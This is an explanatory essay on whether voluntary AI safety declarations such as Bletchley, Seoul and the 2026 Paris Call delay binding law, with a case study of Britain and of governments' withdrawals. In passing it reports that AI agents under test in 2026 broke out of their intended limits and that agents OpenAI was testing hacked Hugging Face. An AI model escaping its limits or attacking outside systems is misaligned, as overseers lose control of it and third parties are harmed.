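# Do nonbinding AI safety pledges serve to avoid binding rules?

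## What the charge of safety-washing claims

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have signed a series of declarations on the safety of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. None of these declarations has legal force. Many of the signatories have, over the same years, opposed, delayed or weakened laws that would bind them. Critics call the combination safety-washing: endorsing safety measures mainly for the reputation they bring, while avoiding the limits they imply. Defenders answer that a technology moving this fast needs rules that can change quickly, or that a pledge is how a law begins. Five pledges carry most of the dispute:

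- July 2023, White House voluntary commitments: AI companies, with the Biden administration.
- November 2023, Bletchley Declaration: governments, at the AI Safety Summit in Britain.
- May 2024, Frontier AI Safety Commitments: AI companies, at the Seoul summit.
- September 2026, White House accord: the Trump administration and six technology companies.
- November 2026, Paris Call: nine governments and nine companies.

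The French presidency (Élysée, 2026) published the Paris text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, while the Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the source of the signatory count above. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies as signatories. The text is separate from the statement from the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, which had 62 signatories and, according to Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, stopped short of concrete measures.

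### Hard law, soft law and red lines

Hard law is legally binding and enforceable, and includes treaties, statutes and regulations. Soft law covers rules that states or companies endorse without any legal obligation to follow them, such as declarations, pledges and codes of conduct.

The border between hard and soft law is not that clean. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) uses a definition from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who grade agreements on obligation (whether the text binds), precision (whether it specifies conduct) and delegation (whether a third party interprets and applies it). An agreement is fully hard when it scores high on all three, and it softens as any of them weakens. A binding treaty so vague that each party decides for itself what to do is soft in this sense. A judge still has to decide, yes or no, whether a text binds, but for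 the people negotiating it, hardness is a matter of degree.

The Paris Call's obligations are soft throughout, but some clauses are more precise than others. Developers commit to having a way to shut down models under their control, including during training, and an outsider with access could check whether they have one. They also commit to supporting independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could arguably comply by carrying on as before. On delegation, the signatories accept national authorities' oversight of any standards those authorities set, but they create no body to judge whether anyone has kept the declaration.

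Pledges also differ in the kind of rule they contain. Some state a general principle, which sets out a value or an aim. The Paris signatories "affirm the principle of responsibility and accountability", and it is hard to say what would break that pledge. Others contain a conditional prohibition, which forbids something until a condition is met. At Seoul, companies undertook to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Similarly, under OpenAI's safety framework, its published policy on testing for severe risks and responding to them, the company halts further development above a critical level of cyber-offence capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The effect of such a rule depends largely on who decides what is adequate, and in a company's own framework the company decides.

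A red line is a specific behaviour, use or level of risk that is unacceptable whatever its benefits. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign begun in September 2025 under two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, describes red lines as prohibitions that hold "under any circumstances". Its examples include handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system. The campaigners also cite the Seoul thresholds and OpenAI's halt clause as red lines already taking shape. By the campaign's own definition, these are conditional prohibitions because each ends once the safeguards are in place, so calling them red lines overstates what companies have promised.

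Both specific prohibitions and general principles can be either binding or nonbinding. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 states adopted, is nonbinding but contains a red line against social scoring. The EU AI Act is binding and bans some uses outright. The Council of Europe's AI convention also binds its parties, but to something close to a general principle, that AI systems be compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. CeSIA's complaint that the Paris Call lacks teeth and Stanciuc's point about the absence of shared risk limits therefore identify two separate defects. Putting the same wording in a treaty would not add a shared limit to enforce.

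### Where the word comes from

The term "greenwashing" dates from the 1980s and describes environmental claims that hide less attractive practices. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) treats such conduct as an attempt to gain legitimacy that can later backfire through lost trust and regulatory penalties.

By 2018 the suffix "-washing" had reached technology policy. Wagner (2018) made the accusation in his title, *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, and used "ethics-washing" in his subtitle. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines the term more fully as companies adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would require real concessions. Its evidence includes an ethnography of Silicon Valley in which people at ethics events routinely described ethics as self-regulation needed to hold off government. This is unusually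 direct evidence of motive, but it doesn't show whether the strategy worked.

Other definitions leave regulation out. The Carnegie Council describes ethics-washing as feigning ethical consideration to improve how others see a person or organisation. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, applies the label where ethics becomes a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint. A company could fit either definition even if no one had proposed a law. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) accepted that companies use "ethics" to support self-regulation and hands-off government, but she named an opposite error, "ethics bashing", in which critics dismiss ethics altogether because companies have abused the word.

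"Safety-washing" inherited this ambiguity. Three weeks after the Bletchley summit, AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, applied the word to the event. It objected that world leaders had lent the summit legitimacy, and it accused OpenAI of asking politicians for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private. The piece provided no documents to support the lobbying claim. Its main complaint was instead that testing frontier models reveals little about the harms that arise when people use them.

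Researchers also use "safety-washing" to mean presenting general capability gains as progress on safety, which has nothing to do with legislation. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure safety or just general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, based on the main axis of variation in the models' standard benchmark results, and correlated it with the models' results on safety benchmarks. MT-Bench, which developers use to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability; the paper counts anything under 40% as low. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, get a higher MT-Bench score and report it as progress on safety. This can happen without a pledge or any intent to deceive, so it is separate from the charge against signatories.

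### Four claims in one charge

Someone who accuses a signatory of safety-washing may be making any of four claims:

1. Signing brings the signatory legitimacy.
2. The signatory does not keep the pledge.
3. The same signatory works against binding rules.
4. The pledge makes binding rules less likely, or weaker. This effect is called crowding out.

The claim that signing a pledge brings a company legitimacy is probably the easiest to accept. Evidence for it would come from surveys, or from how legislators and investors talk about a company before and after it signs. The claim is probably also the least damaging, because soft law relies in large part on reputation. A company that gained no standing by signing would have little standing to lose by breaking its word, so an honest pledge should bring legitimacy too.

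A pledge must be precise for anyone to show that a signatory broke it. A commenter on *Beware safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that it is hard to show that a company is doing AI safety wrong because nobody knows the correct approach, whereas anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions. This seems right about whether a company is safe overall, but much less so about narrow questions, such as whether it published a document by the date it promised.

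A company can also keep a pledge without changing its conduct, if it pledges to do what it already does. Shaffer and Pollack quote the legal scholar Kal Raustiala on the difference between compliance, where conduct matches a rule, and effectiveness, where the rule caused the conduct.

Evidence that a company has worked against binding rules comes from lobbying disclosures, votes and replies to consultations. A company that opposes one bill does not necessarily oppose all legislation. It may fight a state statute because it wants a national one, or because the bill is badly drafted. The rules it supported, and whether it put any effort into supporting them, matter as much as the rules it opposed.

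Crowding out is a different claim because it concerns how legislators and voters respond to the pledge. Suppose a company signs a pledge in May and gets good press. By the following spring, it has missed its own deadline for publishing test results, and its lobbyists are opposing a bill that would make publication compulsory. The bill fails by thirty votes, but the majority opposes regulation of any industry and would have voted the same way if nobody had signed a pledge. In this case, the company gained legitimacy, broke its word and fought the bill, but the pledge did not affect the outcome. The lobbying might have changed a closer vote, but lobbying and signing are separate acts, so showing the effect of one does not show the effect of the other.

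A pledge can also crowd out binding rules when the company that signed it has done nothing wrong. The company might keep every line of its pledge and never lobby, while legislators see its good conduct and conclude that they don't need to legislate.

### Two other readings of the same conduct

One defence is that signatories have good reasons to prefer flexible rules. Shaffer and Pollack collect serious advantages of soft law from the literature. It is easier to negotiate and intrudes less on sovereignty, and states can revise it as they learn. They may also promise more when they don't have to fear enforcement. Hard law works worst when it assumes fixed conditions but the facts keep changing, as they do in frontier AI. Soft law is also open to parties that cannot join a treaty. In the Paris Call, the nine companies signed the same text as the nine governments. Abbott and Snidal think soft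 law is often preferable "on its own terms", even if no treaty follows. Someone who believes this about AI will sign pledges and oppose statutes without contradiction.

The other defence treats the pledge as a first step. Abbott and Snidal describe how nonbinding instruments can lead to binding commitments, a process known as hardening. Parties use the nonbinding phase to reduce uncertainty and build agreement, then write the result into law. Even the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, who want binding limits, reason this way. They proposed turning the Seoul pledges into shared risk thresholds that governments could then put into national regulation. If they are right about how this works, pledges make binding rules more likely, which is the opposite of the crowding-out claim.

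These two defences are less compatible than they look. If flexible rules are the right permanent arrangement, no law needs to follow, but if the pledge is a first step, a law should follow eventually. A signatory who calls the pledge a first step while resisting every proposed law therefore has to explain that resistance in a way that someone who defends only flexibility does not.

Shaffer and Pollack argue that both pictures leave something out, because states also use soft law as an antagonist, to undermine hard law they dislike. They expect soft and hard law to reinforce each other where powerful states agree, and to work against each other where those states are in conflict over who bears the costs. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. This gives the critics a credible mechanism. It requires disagreement among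 powerful states, which is plausible enough for AI, since neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call. But the mechanism fits the safety-washing charge imperfectly, because the soft law Shaffer and Pollack describe mostly counters existing hard law, while much of the charge concerns laws that nobody has yet passed.

### The law that would have passed otherwise

A pledge made a law less likely if the law's chance of passing was lower with the pledge than it would have been had nobody signed. We can observe only one of these two situations. Suppose a bill had a 10% chance of passing without the pledge and a 5% chance with it. The pledge would have halved the bill's chances, but the bill would probably have failed either way. A single failed bill is therefore almost no evidence that a pledge crowded out a law.

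Counting many cases is of limited help in showing whether pledges prevent or delay laws, because pledges do not appear at random. Companies have the most reason to offer them when pressure for legislation is high, so places with pledges may end up with more laws even if each pledge delayed a law. Governments that never meant to legislate may also like pledges because they provide something to announce. Pledges would then coincide with an absence of laws that they did not cause.

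The strength of a law matters as well as whether it passes. A pledge might make a weak statute more likely, because the wording is ready and the companies have already accepted it, and make a strong statute less likely for the same reason. The pledge would then have both hardened into law and crowded out a stronger law, and both sides could cite the same statute as proof.

The charge of safety-washing depends on what governments would have done without the pledges, and people disagree about that. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) contends that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, a binding treaty was never close in these years, and the international declarations had little to displace. That argument does not apply to national and state legislatures, where bills had sponsors and opponents. It also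 cannot settle the question, because it is itself a judgement about what governments would have done in other circumstances. Better evidence would be a legislator who gives a pledge as the reason for dropping a bill, or an older industry where pledges came first and the record already shows whether binding law followed.

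## The Bletchley Declaration and the law that Britain did not pass

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and has claimed a leading role in frontier AI safety ever since. The host country is a reasonable place to look for binding law that followed from a nonbinding declaration, but three years later Britain has no statute on frontier AI.

### What the signatories agreed to

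Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India and Kenya, endorsed the declaration at the summit, as did the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, recognises a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and names both deliberate misuse and loss of control as dangers.

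The declaration's commitments are much weaker than its account of the risks. Governments resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, through existing international forums and further summits. Their joint agenda is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective risk-based policies" in each country, which may differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks. They assign developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encourage them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

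The Bletchley Declaration does not forbid any AI system, capability or use. It sets no deadline for governments to act (the only future date is for the next meeting, in 2024) and gives no one the job of checking compliance. On Abbott and Snidal's scale of obligation, precision and delegation, it is about as soft as an agreement can be. Britain therefore did not breach it by failing to legislate, and it is hard to think of a domestic policy that would clearly have breached it.

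The declaration's wording leans slightly towards light regulation, since it says countries "should consider the importance of a pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. "Pro-innovation" was the British government's own label, used in the title of its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. A minister who wanted to hold off a bill could have quoted the declaration. But the EU signed it too, while finishing the AI Act, so the phrase can't have constrained anyone much.

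On the second day, a smaller group backed a statement that gave governments a part in testing frontier models, which until then had been left to the companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the group's members, which included ten countries, the EU and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not China.

### Too early, and too slow

A week before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* quotes him asking how the government could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". The employers' federation CBI (2023) welcomed the decision the same day. But in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the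 idea that nobody understands AI overly bleak. He said it ignored years of research into how the technology works and how to reduce its worst risks.

Sunak's premise was partly right. The signatories at Bletchley also wrote that frontier capabilities "are not fully understood", but they treated this as a reason for urgency. Ignorance is a good reason not to fix detailed technical limits in a statute, but a much weaker reason not to make developers report incidents or give a public body access to models before release, because a government would learn what it doesn't know through duties like these.

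The King's Speech of November 2023, which set out the government's bills for the coming session, contained no AI legislation. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, gave the Commons a second reason for not legislating. She said the government preferred global agreement because it could not wait a year for a law to pass, according to LBC's *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary* (2023). She also said that a law would "absolutely" come in future. The government was therefore arguing both that it was too early to legislate and that legislating would take too long. These positions are consistent only if the pledge is a stopgap and work on a law starts straight away. On Donelan's estimate, a bill introduced that month could have been law by the end of 2024, although the general election of July 2024 would probably have interrupted it.

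Donelan also applied the argument about timing to modest measures. The government had committed to a statutory duty on existing regulators to have regard to the white paper's five principles, which include safety and fairness. Computer Weekly reported that when a committee chair asked whether the government would introduce the duty, Donelan replied that acting too quickly could stifle innovation and that "no country has a full handle on exactly what the risks are".

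Weeks before the Seoul summit of May 2024, an MP asked her why the government had been slow to introduce safeguards for the most advanced models. She replied, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions*, that Britain had set up the summits and the world's first AI Safety Institute, and would not produce "out-of-date legislation as a gimmick". Of all the British statements from these years, this comes closest to a minister offering soft law in place of hard law. She used the summits to answer a demand for law, as critics say governments do. This does not prove that soft law crowded out hard law, because the government had no bill to drop and her stated reason for waiting was still that ministers needed to understand the risks first.

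In Seoul, the Technology Secretary argued the opposite. She said cooperation at the summits would help Britain form its domestic legislation, according to LBC's *AI safety summits could help shape UK legislation, Technology Secretary says* (2024). This argument defends the pledge as a first step, so if it is right, a law should follow.

### The promised bill

For a short time the prediction seemed correct. Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and it made a similar commitment in that month's King's Speech, as Rough (2026) recounts in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. This is evidence against the simple view that voluntary pledges crowd out law, because eight months after Bletchley the declaration had not weakened support for legislation enough to keep it out of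 the winning party's programme.

The bill was then delayed. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness to a parliamentary committee passed on rumours that the consultation had moved into the following year. The witness expected a very narrow scope because the government had spoken of regulating "tomorrow's models, not today's". In November 2025 a minister told the Lords that the government could not confirm the timing of any bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). The reason, Hersey (2025) reported in *No UK AI bill timeline until copyright discussion complete, minister says*, was that discussing a timetable would be "premature" until the government had finished its consultation on AI and copyright. A month later Liz Kendall, by then the technology secretary, all but confirmed that there would be no bill, according to Influence's *December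 AI policy update* (2025).

The King's Speech of May 2026 announced 37 bills. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, noted the absence of an AI bill. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) highlighted a bill that would instead give a statutory basis to "sandboxes" in which businesses can test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules.

None of these ministers gave the Bletchley Declaration as a reason for delay. Their stated reason was copyright, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Anyone who thinks soft law displaced the bill therefore needs a less direct explanation, perhaps that the summits and the institute made delay politically easier because the government could always point to them as evidence that it was acting. Rough's account is consistent with this, since she describes the government turning to summits and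 testing bodies in the absence of a regulatory framework. But it is equally consistent with a government that put growth first and would have shelved the bill anyway.

### The position at the end of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test broke out of their intended limits at OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at cabinet. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September that the government was responding with £115 million for AI biosecurity and incident response, new security guidance, and a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that obliges operators of critical services to manage cyber threats. He did not announce a frontier AI bill, so the companies that build the models remained under voluntary arrangements, even though Britain was willing to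 bind the organisations that a misbehaving model might attack.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its chair, Alex Sobel, had just introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, a hypothetical AI with greater intellectual capacity than humans. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

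Narayan set out the government's reasoning on 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). "We will legislate wherever necessary", he said, but he argued that laws are of little use without institutions able to act on them. His example was the factory inspectorate, which Britain created in 1833 because earlier laws protecting child workers had gone unenforced. He is right about the value of inspectors, but the comparison is awkward for his policy because Britain has AI inspectors without an AI law, whereas Parliament had already passed laws for the factory inspectors to enforce.

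On 18 November the Commons business committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It wanted a regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause high-risk training and prohibit a model's deployment. The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* also records the committee's warning that pursuing international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. This warning comes close to directly rejecting what Donelan told the Commons in 2023.

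Burnham gave the government's latest position on 30 November. The Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) that he told MPs AI was at a "tipping point" and that the institute believed, without being certain, that capabilities could outrun human control. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reported that he had accepted that the existing approach might not always be enough. His main proposal was a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement that he hopes the G20 will sign in November 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it would have four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and use for public benefit. The announcement contained no frontier AI bill and did not describe the compact as legally binding. In the meantime,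 Burnham asked the companies to be transparent.

### What Britain built without a law

The best evidence against this argument is the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Narayan told Parliament that it "grew out of the commitments made at Bletchley Park". The declaration mentions only "relevant public sector capability", not an institute, so the summit probably deserves more credit than the text. The institute tests frontier models before and after release and employs over a hundred technical experts. In May 2026 it published results showing that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The institute's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, and the chancellor's 2026 Budget added £120 million for work on standards, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must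 not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*.

A frontier AI statute would have needed a body like this, and recruiting one from scratch could have taken years, so Britain did a slow part of the job early. But the institute has no power to compel developers, who deal with it voluntarily, as the human rights committee stressed in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed three things that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the public and company assessments of a model differ. The last matters most, because if the institute judges a model dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer can still release it.

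Governments at the Bletchley summit also backed a shared report on the science of AI risks, which became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. The report sets out which risks have good evidence behind them and where experts disagree, work that a legislature would otherwise have to commission before drafting a bill. However, its writers depend largely on what companies and researchers choose to publish, whereas a statute could oblige companies to disclose what they know.

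People have also used both the safety report and the institute to argue for legislation. The witness who complained about the delayed bill pointed out that the government had no plan to address the range of risks in its own safety report. The business committee praised the institute's expertise, then cited its lack of powers as a reason to create a regulator. If nonbinding commitments do harden into law, the process should begin roughly this way. So far these arguments have changed what committees ask for but have not led the government to introduce different legislation.

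### Signatories that legislated anyway

The European Union and China both signed the declaration at Bletchley and both have binding rules on AI, but the dates make it unlikely that the declaration led to those rules. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the makers of foundation models, the large models on which other products run. China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. The declaration might have helped slightly in Brussels, where negotiators reached a political deal on the Act five weeks after the summit, while frontier risks were fresh in the news, but this is speculation. Both cases show that a government can sign a nonbinding declaration and still make binding law. They are a weak test of whether such declarations displace binding rules, however, because a law already under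 negotiation or in force is harder to displace than one that nobody has drafted, and in November 2023 Britain had only promised one.

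## Governments that withdrew from safety declarations

The United States and Britain both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, but fifteen months later both refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in the same series. Their refusal is hard to reconcile with the charge of safety-washing, because a government that dislikes binding rules should sign every declaration if signing brings legitimacy and has no drawbacks.

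### The revoked executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety days before the Bletchley summit. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In a replacement order three days later, he described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 platform for much the same reason.

Biden's order was more binding than anything governments agreed at Bletchley, because it required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government. Trump's revocation removed that legal duty but left in place the voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House in July 2023, since a president cannot withdraw a company's promise for it. Trump revoked the order publicly and gave his reasons, so the first American withdrawal did not fit the pattern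 that critics describe, in which a government keeps its pledges for show and quietly avoids law.

### The Paris refusals

The statement from the Paris AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 was mild. Its signatories wanted AI to be open, inclusive, ethical, safe and sustainable, and they favoured more coordination of international governance. They also wanted countries to avoid market concentration, according to Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris*. CNA's *Macron vows at summit France to 'deliver' on AI acceleration* reported that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, complained before the summit closed that a leaked draft did not even mention the dangers of powerful systems. China, India and the European Union signed. News reports give different numbers of signatories, partly because the 73 entries in the Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration*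 include bodies such as UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face as well as governments.

The United States gave no immediate reason for refusing to sign, according to Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill. Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit comes closest to an explanation. In it, he warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'* (Katz, 2025) reports that he also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

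The prime minister's spokesman first said that Britain had not signed the Paris AI summit declaration because the government could not agree to all parts of the text. A spokesperson added that Britain would only join initiatives in its national interest. Britain later said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address threats to national security, according to a Guardian report relayed by LB.ua's *США та Британія відмовились підписати комюніке саміту щодо ШІ в Парижі* (2025).

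The two governments gave nearly opposite reasons for refusing. Vance said that governments were regulating too much, while Britain said that the text didn't address security enough. Britain's complaint about practical clarity is hard to believe, because the Bletchley text was no clearer and Britain had hosted the summit that produced it. Its complaint about security is more believable, since the Bletchley signatories had singled out cyberattacks and biotechnology. According to LB.ua, British technology companies accused Keir Starmer, then prime minister, of trying to please the new administration in Washington.

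### New names for the safety institutes

Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as AI helping people build weapons, and would not cover bias or freedom of speech. In June the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

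Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, called the changes a "branding makeover" and described them as part of a wider retreat. In the same months, the EU withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm from AI, and the G7 leaders' statement on AI that June was mostly about growth and competitiveness.

Renaming an institute is weak evidence of a change in policy. The British institute kept testing frontier models for catastrophic risks after it dropped the word "safety", and its new name is consistent with both the reason Britain gave for refusing to sign in Paris and the theory that Britain was adjusting to the US position. Lutnick's explanation is more informative because he attacked the purpose of the old US institute, but he still kept a federal body that evaluates models.

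### New Delhi

The next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, had a theme of humanity, inclusive growth and sustainability. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *US Delegation Heads to India AI Summit Intent on ‘Domination’*, expected the American delegation to spend it promoting American chips, networks and models. They considered the American reversal on AI the sharpest they had seen in five years of comparing national policies. The first Trump administration worked with allies on the OECD's AI principles, which are also nonbinding, but the second decided to leave UNESCO, which issued the most widely adopted recommendation on AI ethics.

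The United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign the declaration in Paris, endorsed the one in New Delhi, as did China. The New Delhi text was voluntary, and secure and trusted AI was one of its seven themes, alongside others such as economic growth and AI for science. Both governments were evidently still willing to sign a broad declaration on AI, at least one that committed them to little on safety.

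### The leaders' call at the UN

Interest in safety declarations revived after the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face. On 21 September, at the opening of the UN General Assembly, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The first 22 signatures came from 20 countries and the European Commission. By late November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill (cited in Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*).

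The leaders asked companies for safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They asked governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could verify compliance and convene states once AI systems cross capability thresholds.

Only a government can make testing mandatory, so it is odd to ask companies for mandatory testing. Some of the signatories could have announced a bill of their own instead. But eight of the first 20 countries belong to the EU and had accepted binding law before they signed. The EU's AI Act, which the Commission proposed, already binds the developers of general-purpose models.

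*World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the first list. The next day, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' words but wanted licences, liability and a halt to the most dangerous development. He also wanted countries to shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements.

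### The Paris Call

France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and in September and October its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, tried to set up a G7 group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), citing Politico Europe, reported that she told the French Senate the United States would not join a statement with the other six members and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. An unnamed White House official called the plan vague and said the administration was worried about unnecessary bureaucracy.

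President Macron then went outside the G7. On 9 November about 50 people met in Paris and online, among them the leaders of eight countries and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) has the fullest account of its contents. Besides the shutdown and evaluation clauses, the signatories agreed to:

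- develop a common framework for evaluating models, with attention to cyberattacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and to loss of control
- publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, in a public repository
- strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents
- open confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks to governments
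- clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

The repository is probably the easiest promise to check, because in a year it will either exist and contain results or not. The liability clause is the most interesting for the dispute over soft and hard law, since governments would normally have to legislate to keep it. But the clause does not specify which way they should clarify the law, so a statute that capped developers' liability would also satisfy it. Libnanews (2026) pointed out that the Élysée's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions.

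Macron wrote afterwards that "we secured commitments from everyone", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). But the first list of signatures had only six states, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but were not on the list. Bessent did not sign for the United States, China had no leader there, and the EU had no official representative. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

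Two weeks later the list had grown to 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders by Macron's count, according to dpa-AFX. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed.

### Market access as the price of refusal

Macron also argued, in the same video message, that agreement to the Paris principles should be a condition of market access. At present, a company that ignores the Paris Call loses some goodwill, but under Macron's condition it could lose its customers in every participating country. Excluding a company from a market takes legal authority, so the proposal amounts to using binding law to enforce a nonbinding text.

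The condition's effect depends on what counts as agreement. If a signature is enough, nearly every company will sign, but that may not change anyone's conduct. If companies must also comply, an authority has to decide what "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" requires in a particular case, and at that point the governments would be writing a regulation. France could hardly do this alone, because it shares a single market with the rest of the EU.

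Others proposed more substantive versions. In *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, LaForge and Orr (2026) suggested that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU members pool their markets and admit only companies that accept pre-deployment testing and independent audits. Pooling matters because a developer can give up one small country's market more easily than all of them together. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted every purchase of an AI system to include the buyer's right to switch it off. These conditions would all apply to companies, so they would give the American and Chinese governments no direct reason to sign, although their companies might lobby them to.

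### Bridgetown and the missed deadline for red lines

Macron was addressing the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados co-hosted and which closed on 23 November. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome. António Guterres, in his last weeks as UN secretary-general, called on member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*.

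Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists what Guterres wanted in the framework: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do this work themselves. Gill said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, the hosts' closing declaration was a political appeal without firm funding. Guterres hoped for about $3 billion in initial pledges to a fund for AI capacity in poorer countries, but the declaration named no donors. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts, but Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from either government.

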